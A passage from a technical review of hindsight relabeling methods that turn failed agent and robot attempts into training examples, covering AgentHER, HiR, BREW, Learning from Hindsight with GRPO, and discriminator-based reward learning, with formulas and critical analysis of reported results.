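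Three PhD students rated a sample of 200 relabeled runs from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. They judged 94.1% of the requests correct when only GPT-4o mini had to approve them, 95.6% when the second judgment came from the same model family, and 97.1% when the two judgments came from different families. They also judged 12 of the 31 rejected requests to be correct.

These counts give estimates of the quantities in the formula. About 86% of GPT-4o mini's requests were right before any filtering. Filtering by its own confidence score kept 93% of the right ones and 34% of the wrong ones, so it was a rather weak check. If the 137 requests that passed both models are a subset of the 169 that passed the first, as the pipeline implies, Qwen removed six wrong requests and 26 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong request does more than four times as much harm as a right one does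 good. The trained agent's success rate rose from 25.7% to 26.5%, but it varied by about half a point between training runs.

The ratings are also less exact than they look. The difference between 94.1% and 97.1% is ten wrong requests versus four. Four of the eight percentages that Ding reports for the two benchmarks don't match any whole number of requests. For example, 35.8% of 32 requests is about 11.5.

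One of Ding's examples shows how two judges can agree on a doubtful label. On GitLab, a site for software projects, an agent had to list a user's open issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. It found 11 open issues, filtered them down to the eight with recent updates, and answered "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found." That was wrong, because the other three had no recent updates. The new request was to list all open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, because a page the agent opened showed all 11. But the agent's final answer mentions only eight, so it would be a poor answer to the new request too.

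The relabeled failures still had a large effect on the agents. Ding trained four models on 500 successful runs plus the relabeled failures and tested them on 200 WebArena tasks not used for training. These models succeeded 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points more often than the same models trained on the successes alone. On ToolBench, which tests the use of online tools, the gain was 7.6 to 11.4 points.

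On WebArena, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a success rate of 17.8% when trained only on successes and 26.5% with the full method. Without the confidence filter, 15% of the new requests were wrong and the success rate was 22.3%. It was still 20.4% when Ding attached random requests to the runs, so 2.6 of the 8.7 points gained seem to come from something other than correct relabeling. Another 2.5 points came from also training the model to prefer each run under its new request over the same run under its original one, which still uses the original pair as an example of failure.

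The success rates on held-out tasks don't depend on the two judges, and the raters saw neither the judges' scores nor the original requests. This makes the evaluation reasonably independent of the method it tests, though all of it comes from a single project.

### Deleting the requirements that were not met

No judge is needed when a program can evaluate the outcome. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trains a language model on multi-step arithmetic. If the model misses the target in its prompt, the method replaces the target with the result the model reached. Most instructions don't have a single numerical target, but many are lists of requirements that a program or a model can check one at a time.

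*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces hindsight instruction replay (HiR), a method for training a language model to write text. An attempt is a single response. Each instruction contains a task, such as writing a critique of a sentence, and a list of constraints, such as using only capital letters. Fixed rules check constraints on things like length and format, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judges constraints on things like style. The nearly 17,000 training instructions have on average about 4.5 constraints checked by rules and 2.7 judged by the model.

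In HiR, a response gets a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. When a response fails, HiR deletes the constraints the response didn't meet and gives it a reward of 1 for the remaining instruction. No model writes new text that could misdescribe the response, so the response satisfies the remaining instruction if the constraint checks were right.

However, errors add up over the constraints, as they did over the four attributes in *HIGhER*. If 95% of the style constraints that the judge passes are truly met, an instruction that keeps three of them is entirely true only about 86% of the time. The checks also don't test whether the response does the task itself. The reward is the product of the constraint checks, which is 1 when there are no constraints to check. As the formula stands, a response that met none of the original constraints would count as a success at the bare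 task, even if it was off topic.

The model writes six responses to each instruction, and HiR replays two of the failures. It picks the two with the highest score:

score = entropy + λ × (share of constraints met)

Entropy is the model's uncertainty about each word, summed over the response. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% each training step, reaching about 23 after 50 steps and about 260 after 100. HiR therefore picks exploratory responses early in training and near misses later.

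Each failed response also stays in the training data with its original instruction and a reward of 0. The model trains on the same response τ with reward 1 under the shortened instruction g' and reward 0 under the full instruction g. Zhang, Yao and colleagues show, after some simplifications, that this adds a term to the training objective:

α π(τ | g') − β π(τ | g)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the response, and α and β are positive weights. Maximizing this term makes the response more likely when the instruction omits the unmet constraints and less likely when it includes them. Because the two instructions differ only in those constraints, the model can learn what the constraints require.

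The robot example shows why the second half matters. Deleting the unmet requirement "red" from A turns it into C, "put a ball in the box". Deletion can't produce B, because A doesn't contain the word "blue". On its own, (τ1, C) would teach the robot that color is irrelevant, but adding (τ1, A) as a failure teaches it that the word "red" rules out what it did.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on seven benchmarks, counting a response as correct only if it met every constraint. HiR beat all the alternatives in 20 of the 21 pairings of model and benchmark. On IFEval, whose constraints a program can check, HiR raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.6% to 81.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with partial credit for each constraint raised it to 77.3%.

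The selection schedule explains only part of the advantage over partial credit. Averaged over the 21 combinations, replaying randomly chosen failures beat partial credit by about 1.9 points, and the schedule added another 1.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement on style constraints could come from learning what this judge tends to score highly. That can't explain the results on IFEval and IFBench, which programs can score. On IFBench, the Qwen model rose from 26.2% to 35.8%.

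### Why deletion makes instructions easier

Any response that satisfies the full instruction also satisfies the shortened one, but not the other way around. Deleting constraints can therefore make an instruction easier but never harder. If a model meets each of seven constraints 80% of the time, independently, it meets all seven 21% of the time. If two are deleted, it meets the remaining five 33% of the time.

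This changes which tasks the model's successes come from. With six responses to the seven-constraint instruction, the model produces about 1.3 full successes on average, and HiR adds two successes on shortened, easier instructions. About 60% of the rewarded examples are then for the shortened instructions. For a weaker model that meets each constraint 60% of the time, the share is about 92%.

HiR deletes a constraint whenever the model fails to meet it, so the constraints the model fails most often become the rarest in the relabeled examples. A constraint the model never meets appears in none of them. The model can still learn from the original failures that something was wrong, but it gets no example of meeting that constraint. Favoring near misses later in training reduces the problem, since fewer constraints are then deleted. Judging by the benchmark scores, which require every constraint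 to be met, the easier mix did no overall harm in these experiments.

*AgentHER* has the same tendency, although its prompt calls for requests as complex as the originals. In Ding's second example, the agent had to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that has a vegan menu and is open after 9 pm on Sundays. The new request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant there with a vegan menu. It omitted the requirements for a Michelin star and late Sunday hours.

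### Running the agent again

A relabeled instruction can also be tested by having the agent attempt it. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) do this to build a knowledge base, a collection of written advice that an agent consults while it works. The agent's weights don't change. A language model summarizes each failed run and writes a new task that fits what the agent did. The agent then attempts this task from the start, a grader marks the new run, and another model turns the result into advice.

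If the grader is right, running the agent again on the new instruction shows that the agent can carry it out when asked. The new run is also free of hindsight bias, since the agent was pursuing the new task from the start. The new attempt and the new instruction form a positive pair for training a reward model, but the rerun doesn't establish that the original attempt satisfied the instruction.

The benchmark's own tasks come with scoring programs, but a newly invented task doesn't. Kirtania and colleagues don't explain how they grade new tasks. If they use a language model, t and u account for its mistakes, as before.

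The paper starts with equal numbers of passing and failing runs and reports that about half of the failures become passes, shifting the split to roughly 66/33. These numbers are inconsistent, because converting half of the failures would give 75/25, and adding the new runs to the old ones would leave the split at 50/50.

Kirtania and colleagues found that relabeling improved the agent's success rate with every search method and on every benchmark they tried. With the best search method, the rate rose from 56.8% to 61.7% on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer, from 59.1% to 62.5% on a customer-service benchmark, and from 46.8% to 48.5% on spreadsheets. But the OSWorld result is based on relabeling only about ten failures, and the relabeled version had extra runs. The researchers don't compare it with a version that uses the same number of extra runs on ordinary tasks, so some of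 the gain may come from more experience.

### What each check guarantees and rejects

| Method | What acceptance establishes | Extra cost | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentHER* | Usually, that two models consider the request satisfied | About $1.40 per 1,000 accepted pairs | Crashes, serious reasoning faults, and requests that a model doubts |
| HiR (Zhang, Yao and colleagues) | That every remaining constraint passed its check | Little, since training already checks the constraints | No failure as unusable, but it replays only two per instruction |
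| BREW (Kirtania and colleagues) | That the agent passed the new task in a new run | A full run for each task, and about 40% more model calls in building the knowledge base | New tasks that the agent fails |

*AgentHER* processed 3,000 failures in about 26 minutes, while BREW needed about 30 minutes for ten. Rerunning also requires resetting the environment, which is easy for a web page but laborious for a robot in a kitchen.

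The methods treat lucky accidents differently. When a robot arm bumps into the blue cube by accident, a judge that reads the log can correctly accept "reach the blue cube", even if the arm could never do it on purpose. BREW would instruct the arm to reach the blue cube and check whether it succeeds. This test makes BREW's successes more useful as demonstrations, but it also discards correct descriptions of things the agent did only once, which a reward model could still have learned from.

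Rejection also changes which kinds of failure remain in the data. In *AgentHER*, 78% of ordinary WebArena failures became accepted examples, compared with only 22% of failures in which the agent kept repeating an action. A reward model trained on positives from such a filter will have few examples of success after a long detour, and it may learn to treat detours themselves as a sign of failure.

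## Training the policy on relabeled failures

The simplest way to use a relabeled failure is to train the policy on it and get the reward from an outside source, such as a simulator or a person. Because only the policy learns, a wrong hindsight instruction can teach the robot a bad habit but can't corrupt the reward for the commanded task. Learning from Hindsight, a method by Xu and colleagues, takes this approach and relabels a robot's failures while the robot is still training.

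The policy is a vision-language-action model, a pretrained network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Engineers usually adapt such a model to new tasks with a few demonstrations and then improve it by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes little progress if the model almost never succeeds, because of how a widely used algorithm turns rewards into updates.

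### Why a group of failures gives no gradient

The algorithm is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on math problems. The policy makes a group of K attempts at the same instruction, and each attempt i gets a reward Rᵢ. The advantage of an attempt measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + δ)

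The mean and standard deviation are those of the group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Earlier algorithms train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO saves that computation by using the group's mean.

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a group's advantages always do.

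If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. The pair (τ1, A) from the table is still a correct example of failure, but GRPO can't learn from it unless another attempt at A gets a higher reward.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common early in training. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time fails all eight attempts in 92% of its groups. By the formula in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a policy that must make ten correct choices in a row, and gets each one right half of the time, needs about 128 groups of eight, on average, before one contains a success. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and a model's relative test performance. Weaker models also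 fail more often, though, so the correlation doesn't show how much harm these groups do.

Other methods can also get a gradient from such a group. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary attempt with the maximum reward when calculating advantages, which gives each of the eight failures an advantage of about −0.35. This makes all of them less likely, but it doesn't indicate what the policy should do instead. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model part of the solution as a hint, so that some of its attempts succeed. *Learning from Hindsight* keeps the attempts and changes the instruction.

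### Scoring the whole group under one instruction

The method relabels a group if its mean reward is below 0.8. It picks one of the failed attempts at random and gives the video to the 235-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen3-VL, along with the commanded instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. The prompt has the model first decide whether the gripper touched anything, for example whether its fingers closed around an object or an object moved in response. If not, the model should answer "Nothing", and the method discards the attempt. Otherwise the model writes one instruction of under 20 words for what the robot did.

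The same model then scores every attempt in the group under the new instruction. It compares the first and last frames of each video, checks each requirement and outputs yes, no or unsure, for a reward of 1, 0 or 0.5. These rewards yield a second set of advantages for the same attempts. The policy trains on both sets, so every attempt also keeps its original instruction and reward.

In the table, the robot was following instruction A in τ1, τ2 and τ4, and all three attempts in this group have a reward of 0. If the method picks τ1 and the model writes B, "put the blue ball in the box", the new rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The advantage is 1.41 for τ1 and −0.71 for each of the others. Training on these advantages makes the policy more likely to do what it did in τ1 when the instruction is B, and less likely to nudge the red ball or stand still. The relabeled group therefore provides one positive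 and two negative examples for B, although the robot was never given B as a command.

These negatives are also safer than random swapped negatives, because the model looks at the video before it counts the attempt as a failure.

Xu and colleagues consider the shared instruction essential because rewards for different instructions aren't comparable. The advantage formula leads to the same conclusion, since if every attempt got its own correct instruction and a reward of 1, the rewards would be equal and the advantages would all be 0 again. In HiR, Zhang, Yao and colleagues do give each replayed response its own shortened instruction and a reward of 1, but they adapt a different algorithm, Reinforce++, which doesn't compare rewards only within a group.

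One new instruction per group still leaves out most of what a model could learn from the attempts. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, give the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist. The walk is a success for "walk to the dentist" and a failure for "walk to the office". In their version of the game Craftax, a program can check 512 goals, and their network learns from each step for all 512 at once, with a slowdown of only 34%. Xu and colleagues have no such program, so their vision-language model has to process each video. This took about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 processors, even with one new instruction per group.

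The scoring step can also filter out bad labels. If the model writes an instruction that none of the attempts satisfies, and then scores them correctly, all the rewards are 0 and the label has no effect. But the same model writes the instruction and scores the attempts, so it may repeat its mistake. In one published example, the robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the model relabeled the attempt as pouring the bottle's contents into the bowl.

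The "unsure" answer doesn't always work as intended either. If one attempt out of eight scores 0.5 and the rest score 0, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the difference between 0.5 and 1, so the uncertain attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a clear success would. Xu and colleagues filter out groups with a very low mean reward, which may remove some of these cases.

### Acting under one instruction and training on another

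In τ1, the policy chose its actions while following A, but the relabeled copy trains it to follow B. The policy might have acted differently if it had received B, so the relabeled attempt is off-policy.

*Hindsight policy gradients* (Rauber, Mutz and colleagues, 2017) points out that hindsight experience replay needs no correction for attempts made under a different instruction. That method's learning algorithm estimates the value of an action from what happens next, regardless of why the agent took the action. GRPO, however, is a policy gradient method, which estimates how to improve the policy by averaging over attempts. That average is correct only if the attempts occur as often as they would under the instruction being trained.

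Rauber and colleagues derive the exact correction. Each reward gets a weight equal to how many times more likely the actions leading up to it would have been under g' than under g:

w = product over steps k of [ π(aₖ | oₖ, g') / π(aₖ | oₖ, g) ]

Here aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the observation, and π is the probability the policy gives to that action. The environment's dynamics cancel out because they are the same under both instructions. If the policy would have made the attempt half as often under g' as under the original instruction, the attempt counts half as much.

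This also reduces hindsight bias. If the policy has already partly learned to reach the blue cube, an attempt in which the arm bumps into it by accident gets a small weight.

Small differences in the ratios compound over many steps. If every ratio is 0.9, the product after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and if every ratio is 1.1, it is about 14,000. Rauber and colleagues found training with these raw products unstable, so they divided each weight by the sum of the weights across attempts. This worked on tasks of up to 50 steps. In the bit-flipping problem with 16 bits, policy gradients without hindsight did no better than chance, while the corrected hindsight version learned reliably. Without the ratios, the results depended more on the training settings.

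In Xu and colleagues' robot experiments, both the plain product and a normalized version did worse than GRPO without relabeling. The plain product had a median of 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and 16.6% of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The largest 10% made up 68.7% of the total weight, so a small part of the data dominated the update.

Xu and colleagues instead use only the ratio for the current step:

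r = π_new(a | o, g') / π_old(a | o, g)

π_old is the policy that made the attempt, and π_new is the policy during the update. The median of this ratio was 0.94. It is biased because it corrects for the action the robot took but not for how the robot got into that position. Once the robot in τ1 is holding the blue ball over the box, it will probably let go under either instruction, so the ratio is close to 1. The ratio ignores the possibility that a robot following B would have reached for the ball in another way.

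GRPO also clips the ratio to limit how much one update can change the policy. On the physical robot, the limits were 0.8 and 1.2. Normally the ratio starts at 1, but here it can start outside the limits. The update then doesn't encourage an action with a positive advantage that is already 1.5 times as likely under the new instruction, or discourage one with a negative advantage that is already half as likely. Zhang, Yao and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for each token (a word or part of a word). They found that replaying failures caused more clipping, but their model still learned faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

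As another safeguard, Xu and colleagues cap the hindsight part of the objective at around the 85th percentile of its early values. They weight that part to be about as large as the ordinary part.

They compare the per-step ratio with the full product, but not with using no correction. Agrawal and colleagues provide better evidence on whether the correction helps. They have the reverse mismatch, because their language model acts on a prompt that includes a hint and then trains on the prompt without it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three math benchmarks was 27.8% with ordinary GRPO, 30.3% with the best uncorrected hint method, and 31.7% with a per-token correction. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages were 17.6%, 17.9% and 19.4%, and another uncorrected method scored 16.4%. The smaller model's results come from a single run per method, but it seems that ignoring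 the mismatch can cancel the benefit of the extra successes.

### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

Xu and colleagues' main experiments use LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The scenes and objects are the same as in the policy's demonstrations, but the instructions require something new, such as moving a different object or putting it somewhere else. The tasks are divided into four sets of ten. Each run has 40 training steps and collects 64 attempts per step, or 512 for the set of long tasks. The researchers repeated each run with four random seeds.

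Learning from Hindsight matched GRPO's final performance after 6 training steps, while GRPO needed about 30. At 64 attempts per step, that is 384 attempts instead of about 1,920. GRPO could use only 20% to 40% of its groups, compared with 70% to 80% with relabeling. GRPO also fell short when it used rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores progress on the commanded task. Learning from Hindsight also improved two other pretrained policies, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT.

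The comparison averages each task's improvement relative to its initial success rate, so going from 1% to 5% counts as much as going from 20% to 100%. Tasks with very low initial success rates can therefore dominate the average. The difference in raw success rates can be less impressive. After 20 steps on Goal, one of the four sets, the success rate was 29.1% with relabeling and 22.8% with GRPO.

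The difference is clearest when the policy starts with no successes. On a simulated task with the instruction "close the microwave", GRPO discarded nearly all of its groups and never succeeded. With relabeling, the policy trained on related instructions, such as putting a mug in the microwave or opening its door. Its success rate on the original task reached 60% by step 60 and eventually 94%.

By the time the success rate reached 94%, the robot had completely stopped going for the mug when told to "close the microwave". The policy had learned to associate the mug with the instruction to put it in the microwave.

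Xu and colleagues also tested relabeling on a physical Franka arm. They first trained the policy on nine tasks with 20 demonstrations each, and then on a new task, "put the green container in the bowl", at which it initially always failed. A person judged whether each attempt succeeded. After 160 training attempts, the success rate was 56% with relabeling and 22% with GRPO. These rates are consistent with 18 and 7 successes in 32 evaluation attempts each, a difference that chance in the evaluation can't easily explain. But they trained with each method only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

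### Which parts of the method matter

Relabeling changes both the instruction and the rewards, so Xu and colleagues also tried changing each one separately. In one version, they paraphrased the commanded instruction and kept the original rewards. In another, they kept the commanded instruction and had the vision-language model score the attempts again. Both versions were only marginally better than GRPO. The advantage formula predicts this, at least for groups in which every attempt fails, because paraphrasing leaves all the rewards at 0, and so does re-scoring if the scores are accurate.

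Random rewards are a more informative test because they produce nonzero advantages. They also helped very little, so giving the discarded groups some gradient isn't enough. Training for more steps on the same attempts didn't match relabeling either.

The strongest evidence comes from a test on the microwave task, in which Xu and colleagues shuffled the hindsight instructions between groups but left the attempts, rewards and advantages unchanged. This broke the link between instruction and behavior, and the success rate fell from 94% to 0%. In *HIGhER*'s noise test, an agent could still learn from mostly wrong instructions because each attribute was right half the time, which kept the instructions informative about the attempts.

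Another ablation varied the success rate below which a group is relabeled. With a threshold of 0.1, the method relabels a group of eight only if every attempt failed. A threshold of 0.5 worked better than this, and 0.8 worked better still. The benefit therefore comes only partly from groups that would otherwise provide no gradient. When a group has some successes, its failures already serve as negatives for the commanded instruction, but relabeling them can also teach the policy about another instruction. Relabeling every group worked less well than the 0.8 threshold, probably because groups that mostly succeed offer few failures to learn from and the extra labels add noise.

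Three features of the prompts each made a difference on the Goal tasks:

- Without the list of objects, the labels were less consistent and less closely tied to the scene.
- Without the option to answer "Nothing", attempts in which the robot touched nothing became noisy positive examples.
- Without the option to answer "unsure", the model had to guess about ambiguous videos, and some of the rewards were probably wrong.

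Removing any of them reduced the gains. The size of the vision-language model mattered less. On another set of tasks, a 30-billion-parameter version kept most of the improvement.

### Imitating relabeled attempts

A simpler approach is to treat each relabeled attempt as a demonstration and train the policy to imitate it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, do this with a language model. After the model answers a question, a script rewrites the instruction to fit the answer, for example according to whether the answer was correct, and the model trains to produce that answer under the new instruction. The training also includes a contrastive loss:

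L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(Pᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Pᵢₖ) ]

Pᵢₖ is the log probability of output i given the question and instruction that belong to output k. The loss treats swapped pairs as negatives, so it is small when each output is much more likely with its own instruction than with the others. On 12 reasoning tasks, this method did better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

When Xu and colleagues adapted imitation of relabeled attempts to robots, its success rate on the Goal tasks after 20 steps was 1.5%, compared with 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight and 22.8% for GRPO. Imitation makes everything the robot did more likely under the new instruction, including fumbling and accidents, and doesn't compare the attempt with others that did better or worse at the same thing. The test doesn't isolate the effect of this missing comparison, because imitation and Learning from Hindsight also differ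 in other ways, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method.

Imitation can work in other settings, as it did for Sumers and colleagues, whose agent already knew how to lift things. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* also uses imitation, but its agent also learns the correct action at every step from an expert. The relabeled attempts only supplement the expert's corrections. The method weights each one according to how closely its images match the new instruction, so a poor match counts for less but never becomes a negative example.

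### When relabeling has little to add

Relabeling depends on the robot failing in different ways. If the robot does the same thing in all eight attempts, an instruction that one attempt satisfies is satisfied by all of them, so all the rewards are 1 and the advantages are 0. Xu and colleagues saw this repetition on the microwave task, where the robot trained with GRPO kept approaching the same mug. The robot trained with relabeling varied its behavior more, perhaps because it got credit for several different things. Adding noise to the actions also helped, until there was so much noise that the attempts became incoherent.

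Generic labels cause a similar problem. If the model writes D, "move something", for the group of τ1, τ2 and τ4, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so the policy learns only to avoid standing still. If the robot had moved something in τ4 too, the group would produce no gradient.

Even accurate and specific labels help only if what the policy learns from them transfers to the commanded task. On the physical robot, the demonstrations included moving the green container, the tape and the bowl, but never putting anything in the bowl. Relabeled attempts such as "move the tape to the bowl" could supply the missing skill, which the policy had to combine with what it knew about the green container. Xu and colleagues attribute this transfer to the pretrained model's ability to recombine familiar objects and skills, but they don't test a policy without that pretraining. The agent in *HIGhER* started from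 scratch, but its hindsight instructions were of the same kind as its commands, so it didn't have to generalize as far.

It is unclear how well the learning transfers to new tasks. Xu and colleagues trained policies on one set of LIBERO-PRO tasks and tested them on eight instructions from another. Relabeling did better than GRPO on five instructions, the same on two and worse on one. In all of these experiments, a simulator or a person also provided the reward for the commanded task. When the agent has to learn that reward too, relabeling attempts only to train the policy adds little.

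## Relabeled attempts as positives for the reward model

When the agent has to learn its reward, relabeled attempts can train the reward model as well as the policy. The attempt paired with the instruction it satisfied, (τ, g'), becomes a positive example, while the attempt paired with its original instruction, (τ, g), remains a negative one. Zhou and Small do this with instructions that people wrote in their own words, and their experiments show that it can help a lot but easily goes wrong.

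The agent follows directions through photographs of real homes, offices and other buildings. The dataset, Room-2-Room, has 7,189 routes, each with three human-written instructions that average 29 words. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within three meters of the end of the route, but the agent has no access to that position and gets no reward from the environment. It learns only from demonstrations, which are correct routes with their instructions.

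### A reward for each step

Zhou and Small's discriminator scores one step at a time. Let s be what the agent has seen so far, a the move it chooses, s′ what it has seen after the move, and g the instruction. The score is

D = exp(u) / ( exp(u) + π(a | s, g) )

u = R(s, a, g) + γ h(s′, g) − h(s, g)

π is the policy's probability of making the move. D is above 0.5 when exp(u) is larger than π, which should happen when the move is more common in the demonstrations than under the policy. R is the learned reward used to train the policy. The terms with h compare how promising the agent's situation is before and after the move, so that R doesn't also have to account for that change. The discount γ is 0.99.

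As usual in adversarial reward learning, the discriminator learns to tell steps in demonstrations from steps in the agent's attempts. Without relabeling, the agent succeeds on 44.9% of new routes in the buildings it trained in. Imitating the demonstrations alone gives 44.5%, so the learned reward adds almost nothing.

### A generator that can describe a route in several ways

The relabeler is a network that takes a route and writes an instruction for it. It trains on the demonstrations in advance, so relabeling can start before the agent's first successes. People describe the same route in different ways, and the relabeler represents the choice of description with a random vector z of 128 numbers.

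During training, one part of the network estimates z from the route and the human instruction together, giving a distribution q(z | τ, g). Another part predicts z from the route alone, giving p(z | τ). A decoder then writes the instruction from z and the route. Training maximizes

E[ log p(g | z, τ) ] − KL( q(z | τ, g) ‖ p(z | τ) )

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the human instruction. The second penalizes the difference between the two distributions, which keeps the values of z used in training close to those the generator can draw later, when it has only the route. Drawing z again can then produce a different instruction for the same route.

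About 80% of the generator's words also appear in the human instructions it is compared with, but only 26% of its three-word sequences do. These figures don't measure whether the instructions are correct, since a correct description can use different words. In one published example, the route in the human instruction ends behind two white chairs, while the route in the generated one continues into a large room and stops at a couch.

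### Three uses for generated instructions

Zhou and Small use the generator in three ways:

- It writes two extra instructions for every demonstration, and these become additional positives.
- It writes an instruction for each of the agent's attempts, and the relabeled attempts become positives for the discriminator.
- The instructions it writes for attempts become new commands for the agent to practice.

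With all three in use, each batch of positives comes from demonstrations half the time and from relabeled attempts the other half. New commands are split the same way between instructions for demonstrations and instructions for earlier attempts. The negatives are always the agent's attempts paired with the instructions it was told to follow.

The process then repeats. Suppose the agent attempts instruction g₁ and the generator describes the attempt as g₂. That attempt is a negative example for g₁ and a positive example for g₂. The agent may later receive g₂ as a command. If the generator describes the new attempt as g₃, the new attempt is a negative example for g₂ and a positive example for g₃.

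Zhou and Small tested every combination. The table also gives the share of generated instructions among the positives and negatives, calculated from the sampling proportions above.

| Extra demonstration instructions | Relabeled positives | New commands | Generated, among positives | Generated, among negatives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0% | 0% | 44.9% |
| yes | no | no | 67% | 67% | 45.0% |
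| no | yes | no | 50% | 0% | 42.7% |
| no | no | yes | 0% | 50% | 39.9% |
| yes | yes | no | 83% | 67% | 50.4% |
| no | yes | yes | 50% | 50% | 50.3% |
| yes | no | yes | 67% | 83% | 44.4% |
| yes | yes | yes | 83% | 83% | 53.0% |

Each success rate is an average over eight runs, and a difference of more than about 1.5 points is unlikely to be chance. Without relabeled positives, no combination beats the original 44.9% by more than 0.1 points. Relabeled positives therefore seem essential to the improvement, but on their own they make the agent worse.

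The full method also helps in buildings the agent has never been in, where it raises the success rate from 30.8% to 35.7%.

### The wording shortcut

Zhou and Small attribute the fall to 42.7% to the generated sentences occurring only among the positives when relabeled positives are used alone. The discriminator learned to recognize these sentences and gave them high rewards regardless of what the agent did.

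The formula for the ideal discriminator shows why this happens. D* = P₊/(P₊ + P₋) means that D*/(1 − D*) = P₊/P₋, and in Zhou and Small's version D/(1 − D) is exp(u)/π. Let q₊(s, g) and q₋(s, g) be how often a situation and instruction occur together among the positives and negatives, and let π₊(a | s, g) be how often the positives then make move a. If the negatives come from the current policy, the ideal u is

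u* = log π₊(a | s, g) + log( q₊(s, g) / q₋(s, g) )

The policy needs to learn from the first term, which is about behavior. The second term doesn't depend on the move. It is zero if the situation and instruction are equally common among the positives and the negatives, but if the instruction never occurs among the negatives, q₋ is zero and the term is infinite. Zhou and Small train the discriminator toward 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, which keeps the score finite, though it can still be high for every move.

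In the ball example, suppose the relabeler writes C, "put a ball in the box", for τ1, and C never occurs as a command. Then (τ1, C) is the only training pair that contains C, and it is a positive. A reward model that outputs 1 for every pair containing C has no training loss on that pair, but it would also output 1 for (τ4, C), where the robot did nothing.

This can happen even if the generated sentences don't repeat. The generator picks the most probable word at each position, so its phrasing is probably more uniform than people's, and a network can learn to recognize that style.

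This serious flaw lowered performance by only 2.2 points because the agent never had to follow a generated instruction in this test, so the inflated rewards couldn't reach the policy directly. The flaw did indirect damage in two ways. First, the discriminator could recognize half of the positives without looking at the route, so they taught it little about behavior. Second, human instructions became half as common among the positives as among the negatives. This adds log 0.5, or about −0.7, to the second term at each step, and a constant penalty for each step may encourage the agent to stop early.

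In another test, Zhou and Small added ordinary hindsight experience replay, which also trains the policy on its past attempts under the generated instructions. The rewards came from the discriminator, so the policy was trained on inflated rewards. The success rate fell to 10.1%.

Relabeling only for the policy gave a success rate of 46.4%, a gain so small that Zhou and Small don't count it as an improvement. Adding policy relabeling to each of the four combinations with relabeled positives lowered the success rate every time, though only from 53.0% to 52.1% for the full method.

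Generated instructions alone create the opposite shortcut. They make up half of the negatives and none of the positives, so the discriminator can give them low rewards because of their wording. Zhou and Small say only that the discriminator generalizes poorly to these instructions, but the formula suggests this more specific reason. It would also explain the larger fall here, 5 points, since the agent spends half of its attempts on instructions for which good behavior may earn no more reward than bad.

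### Every instruction on both sides

The formula implies that every instruction that occurs among the positives must also occur among the negatives, and vice versa. Ideally, each instruction should make up the same share of both sets, so that its wording gives no information about the label. The same rule applies to any feature the model can recognize, including writing style.

Both of Zhou and Small's remedies follow this rule. The extra instructions for demonstrations also serve as commands, so they appear among both the positives and the negatives. A sentence written for one of the agent's attempts may still appear only among the positives, but 67% of the negatives now have sentences in the same style. A reward model that judged by style alone would do best to score a generated sentence 0.56 and a human one 0.33, so style is a much weaker clue than before.

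Assigning new commands works more directly. A sentence that describes one attempt becomes the command for another, and the second attempt serves as a negative example for that sentence. With all three strategies, generated sentences make up 83% of both the positives and the negatives, so a sentence's style alone justifies a score of exactly 0.5.

Following the rule isn't enough to improve the agent. Adding only extra demonstration instructions keeps both sides at 67% but doesn't change the success rate. The rule only removes a shortcut, and the discriminator still needs the relabeled attempts as examples of instructions and routes that the demonstrations don't cover.

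The rule is easier to follow when goals are positions. *Hindsight Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trains a discriminator for a simulated robot arm without demonstrations. The positives are the arm's attempts relabeled with positions it reached as the goals, and the negatives are the attempts with their original goals. The arm reached its target 98% of the time and grasped an object 95% of the time, as often as with demonstrations.

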